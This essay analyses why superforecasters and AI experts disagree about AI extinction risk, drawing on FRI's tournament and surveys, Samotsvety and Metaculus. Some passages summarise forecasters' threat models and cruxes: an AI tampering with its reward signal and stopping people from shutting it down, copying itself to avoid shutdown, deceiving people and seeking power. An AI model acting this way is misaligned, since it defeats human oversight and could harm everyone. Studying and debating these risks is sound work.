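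More worried forecasters countered that AI had recently been beating expert predictions on particular tasks. One argued that most machine learning researchers ten years earlier would have thought the systems of 2022 very unlikely. The four AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute scored in 2025 support the more worried forecasters on this point.

Teams also argued from the lack of precedent. One wrote that even a very generous reading of the base rate made the death of nearly everyone a remote possibility. The best reply came from the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. The institute reports that the group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. This is also a base rate, drawn from different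 cases. Its weakness is that humans design AI, which has no parallel in the mammals' case.

Some sceptics expected AI to spread slowly, as the internet did, with less effect on economic growth than its enthusiasts had predicted. The worried forecasters answered that AI might be able to do AI research, which the internet couldn't. If it could, each improvement would speed up the next, and past technologies would be a poor guide to how fast AI would advance.

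Other arguments were causal, meaning they identified a step toward extinction that would probably fail. The most common was that killing everyone is extremely hard. Extinction in the XPT meant fewer than 5,000 survivors, and one team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. Another team compared such people to raccoons, which humans don't bother to exterminate because they pose no threat. The reply is that an AI wouldn't have to hunt anyone down. It might develop weapons nobody has thought of, or make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. One team imagined an AI that reduced the oxygen in the air to stop metal from corroding.

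Sceptics also expected that several nuclear powers would try to stop an AI from taking over chip factories and mines, and that regulation and safety research would grow along with the danger. One team suspected that forecasters tend to underestimate such defences when they have no base rate. Those with higher estimates answered that people might dismiss a threat that sounds strange, and that a sudden jump in AI's abilities might leave only a few chances to get safety right.

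Many low forecasts also relied on AI having no motive to harm people, or no control over anything dangerous. One argument was that an AI would have no reason to fight over the Earth when space has far more resources. One team's AI expert responded with a motive that doesn't require hostility. Developers train many systems with a reward signal, and a capable system might find it easier to tamper with the signal than to do the task. It would expect people to shut it down if they noticed, so it would have a reason to stop them. Worried forecasters also thought that people would gradually hand over control because AI would be more efficient, and that armed forces would want faster decisions.

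The argument about remote survivors can't explain much of the disagreement, because most of the eightfold gap comes from different estimates of how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity. That likelihood depends on AI's motives, its abilities and the human response.

The forecasts fit the reasons well in one respect. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but they gave AI about five times nuclear war's chance of causing extinction. That makes sense if an AI could keep looking for survivors after a catastrophe. A habit of giving tiny probabilities to anything unprecedented wouldn't reverse the order of the two risks.

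Still, a good argument in a team's summary doesn't prove that anyone based their forecast on it. FRI had asked every team to list reasons for higher and lower forecasts, so the summaries would have included causal arguments even if most members had started with a number and looked for reasons afterwards.

### Assuming that AGI arrives

After the tournament, FRI asked participants to estimate the chance of extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. In another question, it asked them to assume "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak.

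The 78 superforecasters who answered the later survey gave a median extinction estimate of 1% when asked to assume AGI, more than four times their original median of 0.225%. The 1% is usually compared with the tournament figure of 0.38%, but that figure includes superforecasters who didn't answer the later survey. The table compares these 78 superforecasters with the 21 to 23 domain experts who answered.

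| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2100, with nothing assumed | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

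Superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance, and this doubt lowered their extinction estimates. But when forecasters assumed AGI would exist, the experts' median also tripled, and the gap between the groups shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of the disagreement about this century must therefore be about what happens once AGI exists. The threefold gap under transformative AI is harder to interpret. Domain experts gave a lower risk for a world with explosive growth than for one with AGI, perhaps because such growth suggests that things are going well. Their median also came from 23 people, so it can easily shift by a few points.

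The question's wording makes even the fourfold rise uncertain. Respondents were told to assume AGI, but they were asked for the probability of human extinction without AI having to be the cause. The answers of 1% and 6% happen to match what superforecasters and experts gave in the tournament for extinction from any cause. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, but if they took the question literally, assuming AGI may hardly have changed their estimate of the total risk.

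A supporter of the habit account would say that AGI and extinction are both unprecedented, so forecasters who assume AGI will arrive may still be reluctant to predict extinction. On the reasons account, 1% is about what the superforecasters' arguments imply. For example, AGI might cause extinction only if it had a motive, found the means and overcame human defences. Someone who gives each of these a one-in-five chance gets 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

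That calculation is right only if each 20% is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. An AI that wants to get rid of people and is clever enough to find a way would probably also be good at getting past their defences. If the chances are 20%, then 50%, then 50%, the answer is 5%. So even a forecaster who has real reasons and no tournament habit can give too low an estimate by treating connected steps as separate obstacles.

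The answers for 2200 suggest that superforecasters did more than write down a small number. Their median for 2200 was three times their median for 2100, while the domain experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%. A steady annual risk would produce roughly the superforecasters' pattern. If AGI arrived in 2055, a 1% risk over the 45 years to 2100 would compound to about 3.2% over the 145 years to 2200. The experts seem to have thought that if AGI destroyed humanity, it would probably do so fairly soon after it arrived.

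### Whether anyone was listening

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought many of his colleagues had never looked closely at the subject. He wrote that they suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he couldn't get them to examine it closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who was mystified by how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey pointed this person to computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of causation, and the person came to think the problem might be solvable.

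McCluskey understood why they were suspicious. Anyone who had followed AI through headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, and industries rarely switch quickly from overstating their progress to understating it. He guessed that about half of the disagreement was over how powerful AI would become this century. The survey answers suggest a smaller share if "powerful" means AGI by 2070, but he may have meant systems well beyond that.

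McCluskey wasn't impressed by the experts either. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He would have preferred to argue about a few central points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, but the discussion was spread over 59 questions, and FRI asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of them.

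A sceptical participant agreed with much of this but faulted the people worried about AI. In his experience, most of them had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious criticism of their arguments. He also thought the tournament's online forum was a poor place to discuss particular disagreements in detail.

Other participants described carelessness. One recalled a teammate who said that extinction couldn't happen unless God decided to end the world. Another remembered forecasts that gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Someone had also answered fewer than 100 when asked how many people will ever live in the future. The participant who remembered these errors had put AI extinction at 22%, and suspected that many people had treated the estimates of around 10% in the question's background material as the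 most extreme respectable answer. If so, some of the higher forecasts were also too low, for reasons unrelated to tournament scores.

Each of these people saw only a small part of the tournament, and the two who complained about weak arguments were mostly describing people they disagreed with. But they agree that the XPT didn't test the arguments fairly. If superforecasters hardly examined the case for high risk, we can't infer much from their unchanged estimates about whether they were relying on habit or on reasons.

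### Eight weeks of argument

FRI set up a smaller project in April and May 2023 to spend more time on the disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call it an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

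FRI chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them is much wider than in the XPT and doesn't show what superforecasters in general believe. The main question was also slightly different. An "existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

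Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
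| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's median fell by five points, but not all of that drop was due to argument. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4 that March.

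Scott Alexander suggested that many XPT forecasters were new to the arguments about AI extinction and needed more time to absorb them. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that this did not explain the disagreement, since both groups could summarise each other's arguments well and still disagreed. The sceptics may still have given the arguments too little weight, even though they understood them.

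The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI will surpass people at thinking by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group did, so doubt about this can't explain their estimate of the risk. Even if all of their 0.12% estimate came from worlds with such AI, they would have put the risk in those worlds at only 0.13%, or about 1 in 750. Some of them argued that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

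The sceptics' dates are harder for them to explain. They expected AI to outdo humans in nearly all mental work this century, yet their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force in the world was 2450. In its own account of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute lists this gap of three and a half centuries as needing more research. People might keep control for a long time through law, ownership and physical force, which could explain the gap. But a habit of expecting things to happen later than the evidence suggests would also produce a date like 2450, so the gap is some of the best support in the study for the selection argument.

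Rosenberg and colleagues also write that the sceptics were "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the concerned group was more willing to rely on. A superforecaster could have learned both attitudes from tournaments, where change is often slower than expected and clever stories often turn out to be wrong. But two of the 11 sceptics were domain experts rather than superforecasters, and FRI selected the whole group for its low estimates. The study can't show whether people with equally low estimates but no tournament record would have reasoned differently.

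The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several severe outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics therefore thought a terrible outcome was possible. If the yearly risk were constant, their 30% would mean about 2.7% by 2100, more than 20 times their estimate for existential catastrophe by that date. Part of the difference comes from the milder outcomes on the list, and part may come from their belief that AI will gain real power only much later.

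Many sceptics didn't find their estimates reassuring. One called a 1% risk high, and another said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

The definition of existential catastrophe may also have widened the gap. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post largely agreed with the concerned group about how likely AI was to go extremely badly, but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely. If an AI took permanent control and left billions of people alive, most people would consider that a disaster, but it wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe under this definition.

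### Which events would change their minds

Participants in the 2023 project looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

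That effect sounds very small, but it isn't good evidence that either side was closed-minded. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if people expected one question to settle their dispute, they would already disagree less. A forecaster can also be open to large changes in her estimate without expecting it to change on average. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 1% who thinks some warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. She would go up to 3.37% if it appeared and down to 0.41% if it didn't, so the average weighted by those chances is still 1%.

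Sceptics cared most about the development of lethal technologies and about demonstrations that AI seeks power in harmful ways. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Both groups expected to learn little from AI's near-term economic effects or its progress in many ordinary abilities, but thought it would be informative if their own peers changed their minds. That could be deference, though Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence.

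In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at what would change superforecasters' minds about AI extinction risk. They interviewed 24 people, most of them experts, about events that would change their views, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. For the most promising questions, eight forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the extinction risk if it happened.

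All eight had taken part in the adversarial collaboration, and seven held the official superforecaster title, so the study examines some of the same people more closely but adds no new evidence about superforecasters in general. In July 2023, their average estimate of the risk of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.25%. Eleven concerned experts, chosen from the candidates for the earlier project, averaged 16.8%. The table shows how many times higher, on average, each group's estimates would be after certain events.

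| Event | Chance, according to superforecasters | Superforecasters' risk multiplied by | Experts' risk multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030, AI systems block many people's access to money, voting, travel, housing or the internet | 16% | 13 | 1.9 |
| By 2030, a leading AI system deceives people and causes a costly incident | 32% | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 38% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
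| By 2050, AI causes over a million deaths that nobody intended, and the world responds badly | 6% | 23 | not asked |
| Before 2040, AI reaches parity with human intelligence | 53% | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Superforecasters thought AI was about as likely as not to match human intelligence before 2040, and on average that wouldn't change their extinction estimates. This agrees with the survey after the XPT, where assuming AGI closed only a small part of the gap. Superforecasters therefore don't seem to assume that AI will stop advancing. Critics can still say that they accept fast progress but refuse to draw an alarming conclusion from it. The superforecasters would reply that intelligence alone doesn't make an AI dangerous, and that they are waiting to see what it does.

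The first row is weaker evidence than it looks that the forecasters would respond to warning signs, because one person is responsible for nearly all of the effect. That forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven would hardly change theirs on average, and three wouldn't change them at all. One forecaster's strong opinion also accounts for much of the multiplier of 23 for a million deaths. The forecasters agreed more about other questions, such as the one on power-seeking.

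Later, seven of the eight considered four events together. The events were the loss of access to money or voting, the million deaths, power-seeking by AI, and experts judging that extinction-level pathogens would soon be cheap and practical to make. If all four happened, the superforecasters' average estimate would rise by a factor of 10.7, from 0.94% to about 10%. If none did, it would fall to about 0.3%.

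So their estimates aren't fixed, but it would take terrible events to bring them near the figure that the concerned experts already give. Requiring such evidence could be reasonable for people who distrust long theoretical arguments. But the evidence might come too late to be useful, which is what the worried XPT forecasters meant when they said there might be only a few chances to get AI safety right. People's predictions of how they would respond to a disaster are also much weaker evidence than their actual responses.

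### Has anyone asked again?

In May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out, FRI asked a few XPT forecasters whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most didn't. People who would raise their estimate only to 1% if AGI arrived had little reason to change it much for GPT-4, so keeping their forecasts need not mean they were stubborn.

Two superforecasters later raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and one from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five did not change theirs. The average was 0.94% in the answers that McCaslin and colleagues collected between February and May 2024, up from 0.25% in July 2023. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events, or thinking through scenarios, may have caused the change.

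These two people's increases can't account for the whole rise in the average. If eight forecasters average 0.25%, their estimates add up to 2 percentage points. The two increases add another 3.5 points, and dividing the total by seven people gives at most 0.79%. The rest of the rise probably comes from the aggregation method, because the study averaged the scenarios' probabilities separately from the risks within them before multiplying the two.

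Those seven answers seem to be the latest extinction forecasts by superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has published. In its 2026 survey, FRI found that superforecasters' expectations for AI's impact on society have risen since then, but their extinction estimates haven't necessarily risen too. In 2023, they didn't think even AI as intelligent as people would change the risk.

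The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about catastrophe, using the same threshold as the XPT. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The post does not give these medians for superforecasters or mention a question about extinction.

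It does give their forecast for a smaller disaster. The median superforecaster thought there was a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Superforecasters therefore think AI will probably cause serious harm, and they were the most pessimistic of the three groups on this question. But accidents that kill 50 people have many precedents in other technologies, so the version of the selection argument that applies only to unprecedented events would not have predicted a low forecast here.

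## Do groups selected in other ways give different estimates?

In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, the members of Samotsvety, who also have strong forecasting records, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%. If doing well on short-range questions pushed people toward low estimates of AI risk, their estimate should have been low too. People can therefore be good at short-range forecasting and still think that AI is very dangerous. But Samotsvety drew some of its members, and the XPT many of its experts, from a community that worries about AI, so selection may have raised both groups' estimates.

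The table compares the forecasts in Samotsvety (2022) with those of several other groups. Two rows come from questions written by Metaculus users. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) is the closest match to the XPT's question. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) covers the period just after AGI arrives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the survey of AI researchers.

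| Group | Date | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XPT superforecasters (88) | October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI specialists (29) | October 2022 | Same | 3% |
| Metaculus forecasters (76) | October 2025 | Same | 2% |
| Metaculus forecasters (142) | October 2025 | Humans are extinct five years after AGI | 2% |
| Samotsvety (11) | September 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% |
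| Samotsvety members with weaker ties to that community (5) | September 2022 | Same | 14% |
| Researchers at top AI conferences | 2023 | The outcome is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", assuming AI outperforms people at all tasks | 38% of them said at least 10% |
| US college graduates (912) | Published 2023 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 2% |

Only the first three rows use the same threshold and deadline. The Metaculus forecasters answered three years after the other two groups, when AI was far more capable. An AI could take over and leave most people alive, so a forecaster should give takeover a higher probability than extinction. The researchers' question also covers more than extinction, and it assumes very capable AI, which removes one of the main reasons for giving a low probability.

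### What Samotsvety shows

Samotsvety began as a team on INFER, a forecasting site. It then invited people with very strong forecasting records, mostly from Good Judgment Open, and a few of its members are also superforecasters. Samotsvety's members earned their reputations on much the same kind of question as the XPT's superforecasters did. Yet even the lowest of the 11 forecasts of AI takeover was 3%, and the highest was 91.5%.

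The wording can explain some of the difference from 0.38%, but probably not all of it. XPT superforecasters thought roughly one AI catastrophe in five or six would lead to extinction. If one AI takeover in five led to extinction, Samotsvety's 25% chance of takeover would imply a 5% chance of extinction. For the chance of extinction to be 0.38%, only one takeover in 66 could lead to it.

Another Samotsvety forecast is easier to compare with the superforecasters'. The group's members gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070, using the same definition of AGI as FRI's survey after the XPT. The superforecasters in that survey gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The outcomes differ, because an existential catastrophe can leave survivors. But both forecasts assume that AGI arrives, so doubts about whether it will can't explain the gap.

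The group's 11 forecasts are weaker evidence than 11 independent opinions because of how it found its members and what they did together. Some joined through social connections, which tilted the group toward effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a serious danger. Most had at least read a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI might seize power, and they discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings.

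To check for this, Samotsvety calculated a separate figure for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. They gave takeover a 14% chance. They thought transformative AI by 2100 slightly more likely than the whole group did (86% compared with 81%), but less likely to end badly. The XPT's superforecasters seem to have doubted both that AI would become so powerful and that it would end badly. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that they gave only a 2% to 3% chance that annual world economic growth would exceed 15% before 2100, while the AI specialists gave 25%.

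The 14% is fragile because it may average only three people's forecasts. Samotsvety's method drops the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, which would leave three if it was applied to the five. The five had also taken part in the same discussions as everyone else, though reading and discussion don't reliably raise estimates, as the sceptics in FRI's 2023 project showed.

Samotsvety shows that forecasters can have a strong short-range record without giving a low estimate, but it is poor evidence of what good forecasters in general would say. To find that out, we would need estimates from forecasters with equally strong records who were not recruited through friends or because of an interest in AI.

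### The crowd on Metaculus

Metaculus doesn't select its forecasters for accuracy, and its median for AI extinction is closer to the experts' than to the superforecasters'. But its forecasters disagree widely. In January 2025, when 44 people had answered, the median was 1% and the mean was 19.1%. Half of the forecasts were at or below 1%, so the other half must have averaged at least 37%. The median had risen to 2% by October, but with so few forecasters, a handful of new ones could easily have caused that change.

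Forecasts on different questions on the site are also hard to reconcile. *Human extinction by 2100* (jzima, 2017) covers extinction from any cause, and its forecast in October 2025 was 1%, half the forecast for AI alone. The AI question allows for a few thousand survivors, which could explain a small difference. More likely, the two questions attracted different people. Forecasters also get no reward for correctly predicting extinction, which may have lowered some of the forecasts.

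People would still be alive after a catastrophe to score the forecasts, so forecasts of catastrophe should suffer less from this problem. Metaculus forecasters gave a 33% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, the XPT's superforecasters gave 9% and its experts gave 20%. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 27% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, would be due to AI. If catastrophe means the same thing in both Metaculus questions, the implied chance of an AI catastrophe is about 9% (33% × 27%), compared with 12% from the XPT's AI specialists and 2.13% from its superforecasters.

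One comparison on Metaculus does fit the selection argument. Dickens found that the community forecast on a series of questions implied a 12.16% chance of losing more than 95% of the population by 2100. The site's own forecast, which gives more weight to people with better records, implied only 3.66%. Critics can attribute the lower estimate to the tournament habit of favoring the status quo. It would also be lower if less accurate forecasters tend to exaggerate the risk of disaster, as untrained volunteers in the Good Judgment Project exaggerated the chance of change.

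### Who became an XPT expert

The critics' argument about selection applies to the experts too. People who think a risk is large are more likely to study it, and people who study it are more likely to join a tournament about it. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 0.5% and the other 300 put it at 5%. If 2% of the first group and 10% of the second volunteer, 14 volunteers will come from the first group and 30 from the second. The volunteers' median will be 5%, ten times the median among all the researchers, even if nobody exaggerates their estimate.

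FRI's recruitment could easily have allowed this. The team contacted organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, posted on a forum for effective altruists, invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and offered between $2,000 and $10,000. According to FRI's 2023 report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11%.

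These percentages cover all 80 experts, so they may not hold for the AI specialists, whose median forecast was 3%. Attending a meetup also doesn't mean agreeing with what people say there. The figures show that the two groups came from different circles, but not how much that changed their forecasts.

The sorting could have lowered the superforecasters' median as well. A forecaster who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous may leave forecasting to work on the problem, and then count as an expert in the next survey.

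Specialists outside AI also gave higher estimates for their own subject than superforecasters did. The XPT's nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI the ratio was 7.9. Whatever explains the gap on AI therefore probably has to apply to nuclear war too. This pattern would appear if superforecasters discounted anything unprecedented, or if specialists chose their field because it frightened them. The nuclear forecasts in Tetlock's 25-year study showed that specialists don't always exaggerate, but those forecasts were about proliferation, not extinction.

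More experts than superforecasters dropped out (51% against 19%), which could also have raised the experts' final median if the less worried ones lost interest sooner. But that median includes forecasts from 29 of the 32 AI specialists, so dropout probably harmed the debate more than it distorted the estimates.

A reader of FRI's announcement suggested that the experts who signed up and didn't drop out may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. Superforecasters are used to spending months on a tournament, but for an academic it is an odd thing to do on top of a job. Nobody seems to have tested whether these experts were unusually open, though a personality questionnaire would have been enough.

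Surveys of AI researchers avoid some of these problems because they invite people who publish in the field, whatever their views on extinction. In 2022, a survey by the research group AI Impacts found a median estimate of 5% for the chance of an extremely bad outcome if machines reach human-level intelligence. That is far above the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it is fairer to compare it with their 1% for extinction assuming AGI. Only 17% of the people invited to the survey replied, and worried researchers had more reason to reply. In the 2023 survey, only 38% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

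*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, which would be a reason to give the XPT's experts more weight than superforecasters who were new to the subject. But people who are already worried may also be more likely to learn the arguments. The survey didn't follow anyone over time, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

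### Percentages or odds

Selection can't explain all the differences between groups, because similar people can give very different answers when the question changes form. FRI asked 912 US college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to give the chance as "1 in X", after showing them ten examples of other probabilities. These ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

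| Extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for odds, with examples | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

On the second version, the typical respondent thought human extinction less likely than a given baby becoming president. The experiment introduced the odds and the examples together, so it can't show which mattered more. People may write "1%" to mean "very unlikely", while examples such as being struck by lightning or becoming president suggest much smaller numbers. Neither answer is clearly what the public believes, since many respondents probably had no number in mind until FRI asked for one.

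*Public opinion about existential risk*, an online survey of 395 people in the United States, also found a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years. Percentage estimates for extinction from AI alone vary a good deal, though. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a median of around 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, about seven times FRI's 2%, though its respondents' most common answer was around 1%.

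The way people enter an answer matters too. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared a blank box with a visual scale from 0% to 100%, and found that people using the scale gave fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. The effect was strongest among people who were bad with numbers, so superforecasters would plausibly be less sensitive to format than the public, as an FRI employee guessed. But FRI ran the odds experiment only on the public, so we don't know how large the effect is among superforecasters and experts.

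Both groups answered in percentages, so the format can explain the eightfold gap between them only if it affected them differently. The difference wouldn't need to be large, because the gap is less than a sixth of the public's shift, measured in powers of ten. It could have arisen if experts tended to give whole percentages while superforecasters were willing to go below 1%. FRI's background material may have encouraged this, because it listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%.

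Superforecasters did give small probabilities. In the individual forecasts that FRI released, the highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. People selected for their tournament records can therefore still disagree enormously about this risk. Their median of 0.38% could easily change if FRI asked for odds. If it fell to 0.04%, the superforecasters would look ten times as complacent, even though their tournament records hadn't changed.

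## How do Tetlock and the Forecasting Research Institute answer?

Tetlock and his colleagues concede much of the critics' case. In March 2022, three months before the XPT began, he, Ezra Karger and the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov called tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of forecasting existential risk and proposed fixes. Most of these are still untested on questions like AI extinction. Since the XPT results came out, FRI, which Tetlock and Karger help run, has mostly reported the superforecasters' and experts' estimates side by side without saying which to believe.

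*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) gives three reasons for the misalignment: the stakes are extreme, forecasters wait a long time to learn whether they were right, and it is hard to find near-term events that indicate how the long run will go. This concedes the first step of the selection argument, that superforecasters proved themselves on short-range questions, but not the second, that such questions favour people who expect too little change. The paper ends by defending superforecasters with a wager that they will win tournaments about existential risk too. Neither side has won that bet yet, since superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the XPT's first 38 resolved questions.

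### The proposed repairs

One fix is to replace the Brier score with the logarithmic score, which more heavily penalizes forecasters who give rare events too low a probability. This addresses part of the second step, but telling a correct 3% from a mistaken 0.38% would still take hundreds of resolved questions.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also want forecasters to practise in simulated worlds, some stable and some able to run out of control. A forecaster might work with one climate model that hardly departs from its long-term trend and another that implies exponential change. This remedy best fits the critics' complaint, since it would give people feedback from worlds in which expecting little change is a serious mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock admit that researchers have struggled for a century to make training in one subject carry over to another. They also describe the plan as more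 ambitious than a US intelligence programme on counterfactual forecasting that cost tens of millions of dollars.

Conditional trees divide a distant outcome into nearer events that might lead to it, so that forecasters have to say how each event would change their estimate. The paper rates a possible event A with an "evidence ratio":

|mean of p(X | A) − mean of p(X | not A)| / (ε + average spread).

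Here X is the later outcome, the spread is the standard deviation of the forecasters' answers within each branch, and ε is a constant added to the spread. In the paper's invented example, forecasters give a 45% chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and 10% if it doesn't. If their answers had a spread of 10 percentage points in each branch, the ratio would be about 3.5. If the question is instead whether the Red Sox win the World Series, forecasters give explosive growth a 15% chance either way, so the ratio is zero.

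Conditional trees make forecasters show their reasoning, which helps to test whether they carry a habit over to AI. But the evidence ratio doesn't distinguish an irrelevant event from a forecaster who is unwilling to update. In FRI's later study of these trees, superforecasters said that human-level AI before 2040 would, on average, leave their extinction estimates unchanged. An evidence ratio calculated from their answers would put that event close to the baseball result, whether they were right or just unwilling to update.

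The paper also recommends experiments with teams that mix generalists and specialists. It predicts that superforecasters will forecast more accurately than specialists, and that specialists will build better trees but raise more false alarms. It gives even odds that mixed teams would beat both. FRI mixed the groups in the XPT's third stage, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion had little net effect.

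### Why not punish underestimates more?

Some scholars want a scoring rule that penalizes underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because they consider missing a real danger the worse mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reject this idea, saying it would confuse forecasters and damage the field's credibility. They argue that policymakers should weigh the costs of each mistake after receiving an unbiased forecast. They add that if officials ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should educate the officials rather than change the forecast.

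A calculation shows what they are worried about. Suppose a tournament multiplies the Brier penalty by k whenever the event happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is p then gets the best expected score by saying

kp / (kp + 1 − p).

With k = 10, a superforecaster who believes 0.38% should report 3.7%, and an expert who believes 3% should report 24%. The superforecasters' published number would then be higher than the experts' original 3%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

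So the refusal is sound, but it is a reply to a different criticism. According to the selection argument, superforecasters honestly believe numbers that are too low. Neither a proper scoring rule nor a lopsided one would correct that belief.

The paper also predicts that people who think the threats are imminent will favour exaggerating them and deny doing so. That may be true of some people, but a motive for exaggerating a risk doesn't show that the risk is small.

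### Taleb's objection, and steering by short steps

Nassim Taleb's disagreement with Tetlock goes further than the selection argument, to whether anyone should try to put probabilities on rare disasters. The two started a joint paper in 2013 as an adversarial collaboration but never finished it. As Tetlock and his co-authors describe the rival view in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the largest shocks are too improbable to estimate, so the money should go into making institutions "anti-fragile", or able to withstand and even benefit from shocks. The collaboration collapsed partly because Tetlock didn't think this could replace estimating probabilities. He argues that protecting institutions against every extreme risk is very expensive, so someone has to set priorities, and anyone who does so is relying on probabilities at least tacitly.

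Tetlock is right that a limited budget forces comparisons, but needing an estimate doesn't make it accurate, so his argument doesn't support the superforecasters' 0.38%. Setting priorities may also take much less precision than the dispute over AI suggests, since superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when FRI asked them to divide money among the risks. Taleb's objection wouldn't favour the critics either, because if nobody can estimate such risks, the experts' 3% is no better founded than the superforecasters' figure.

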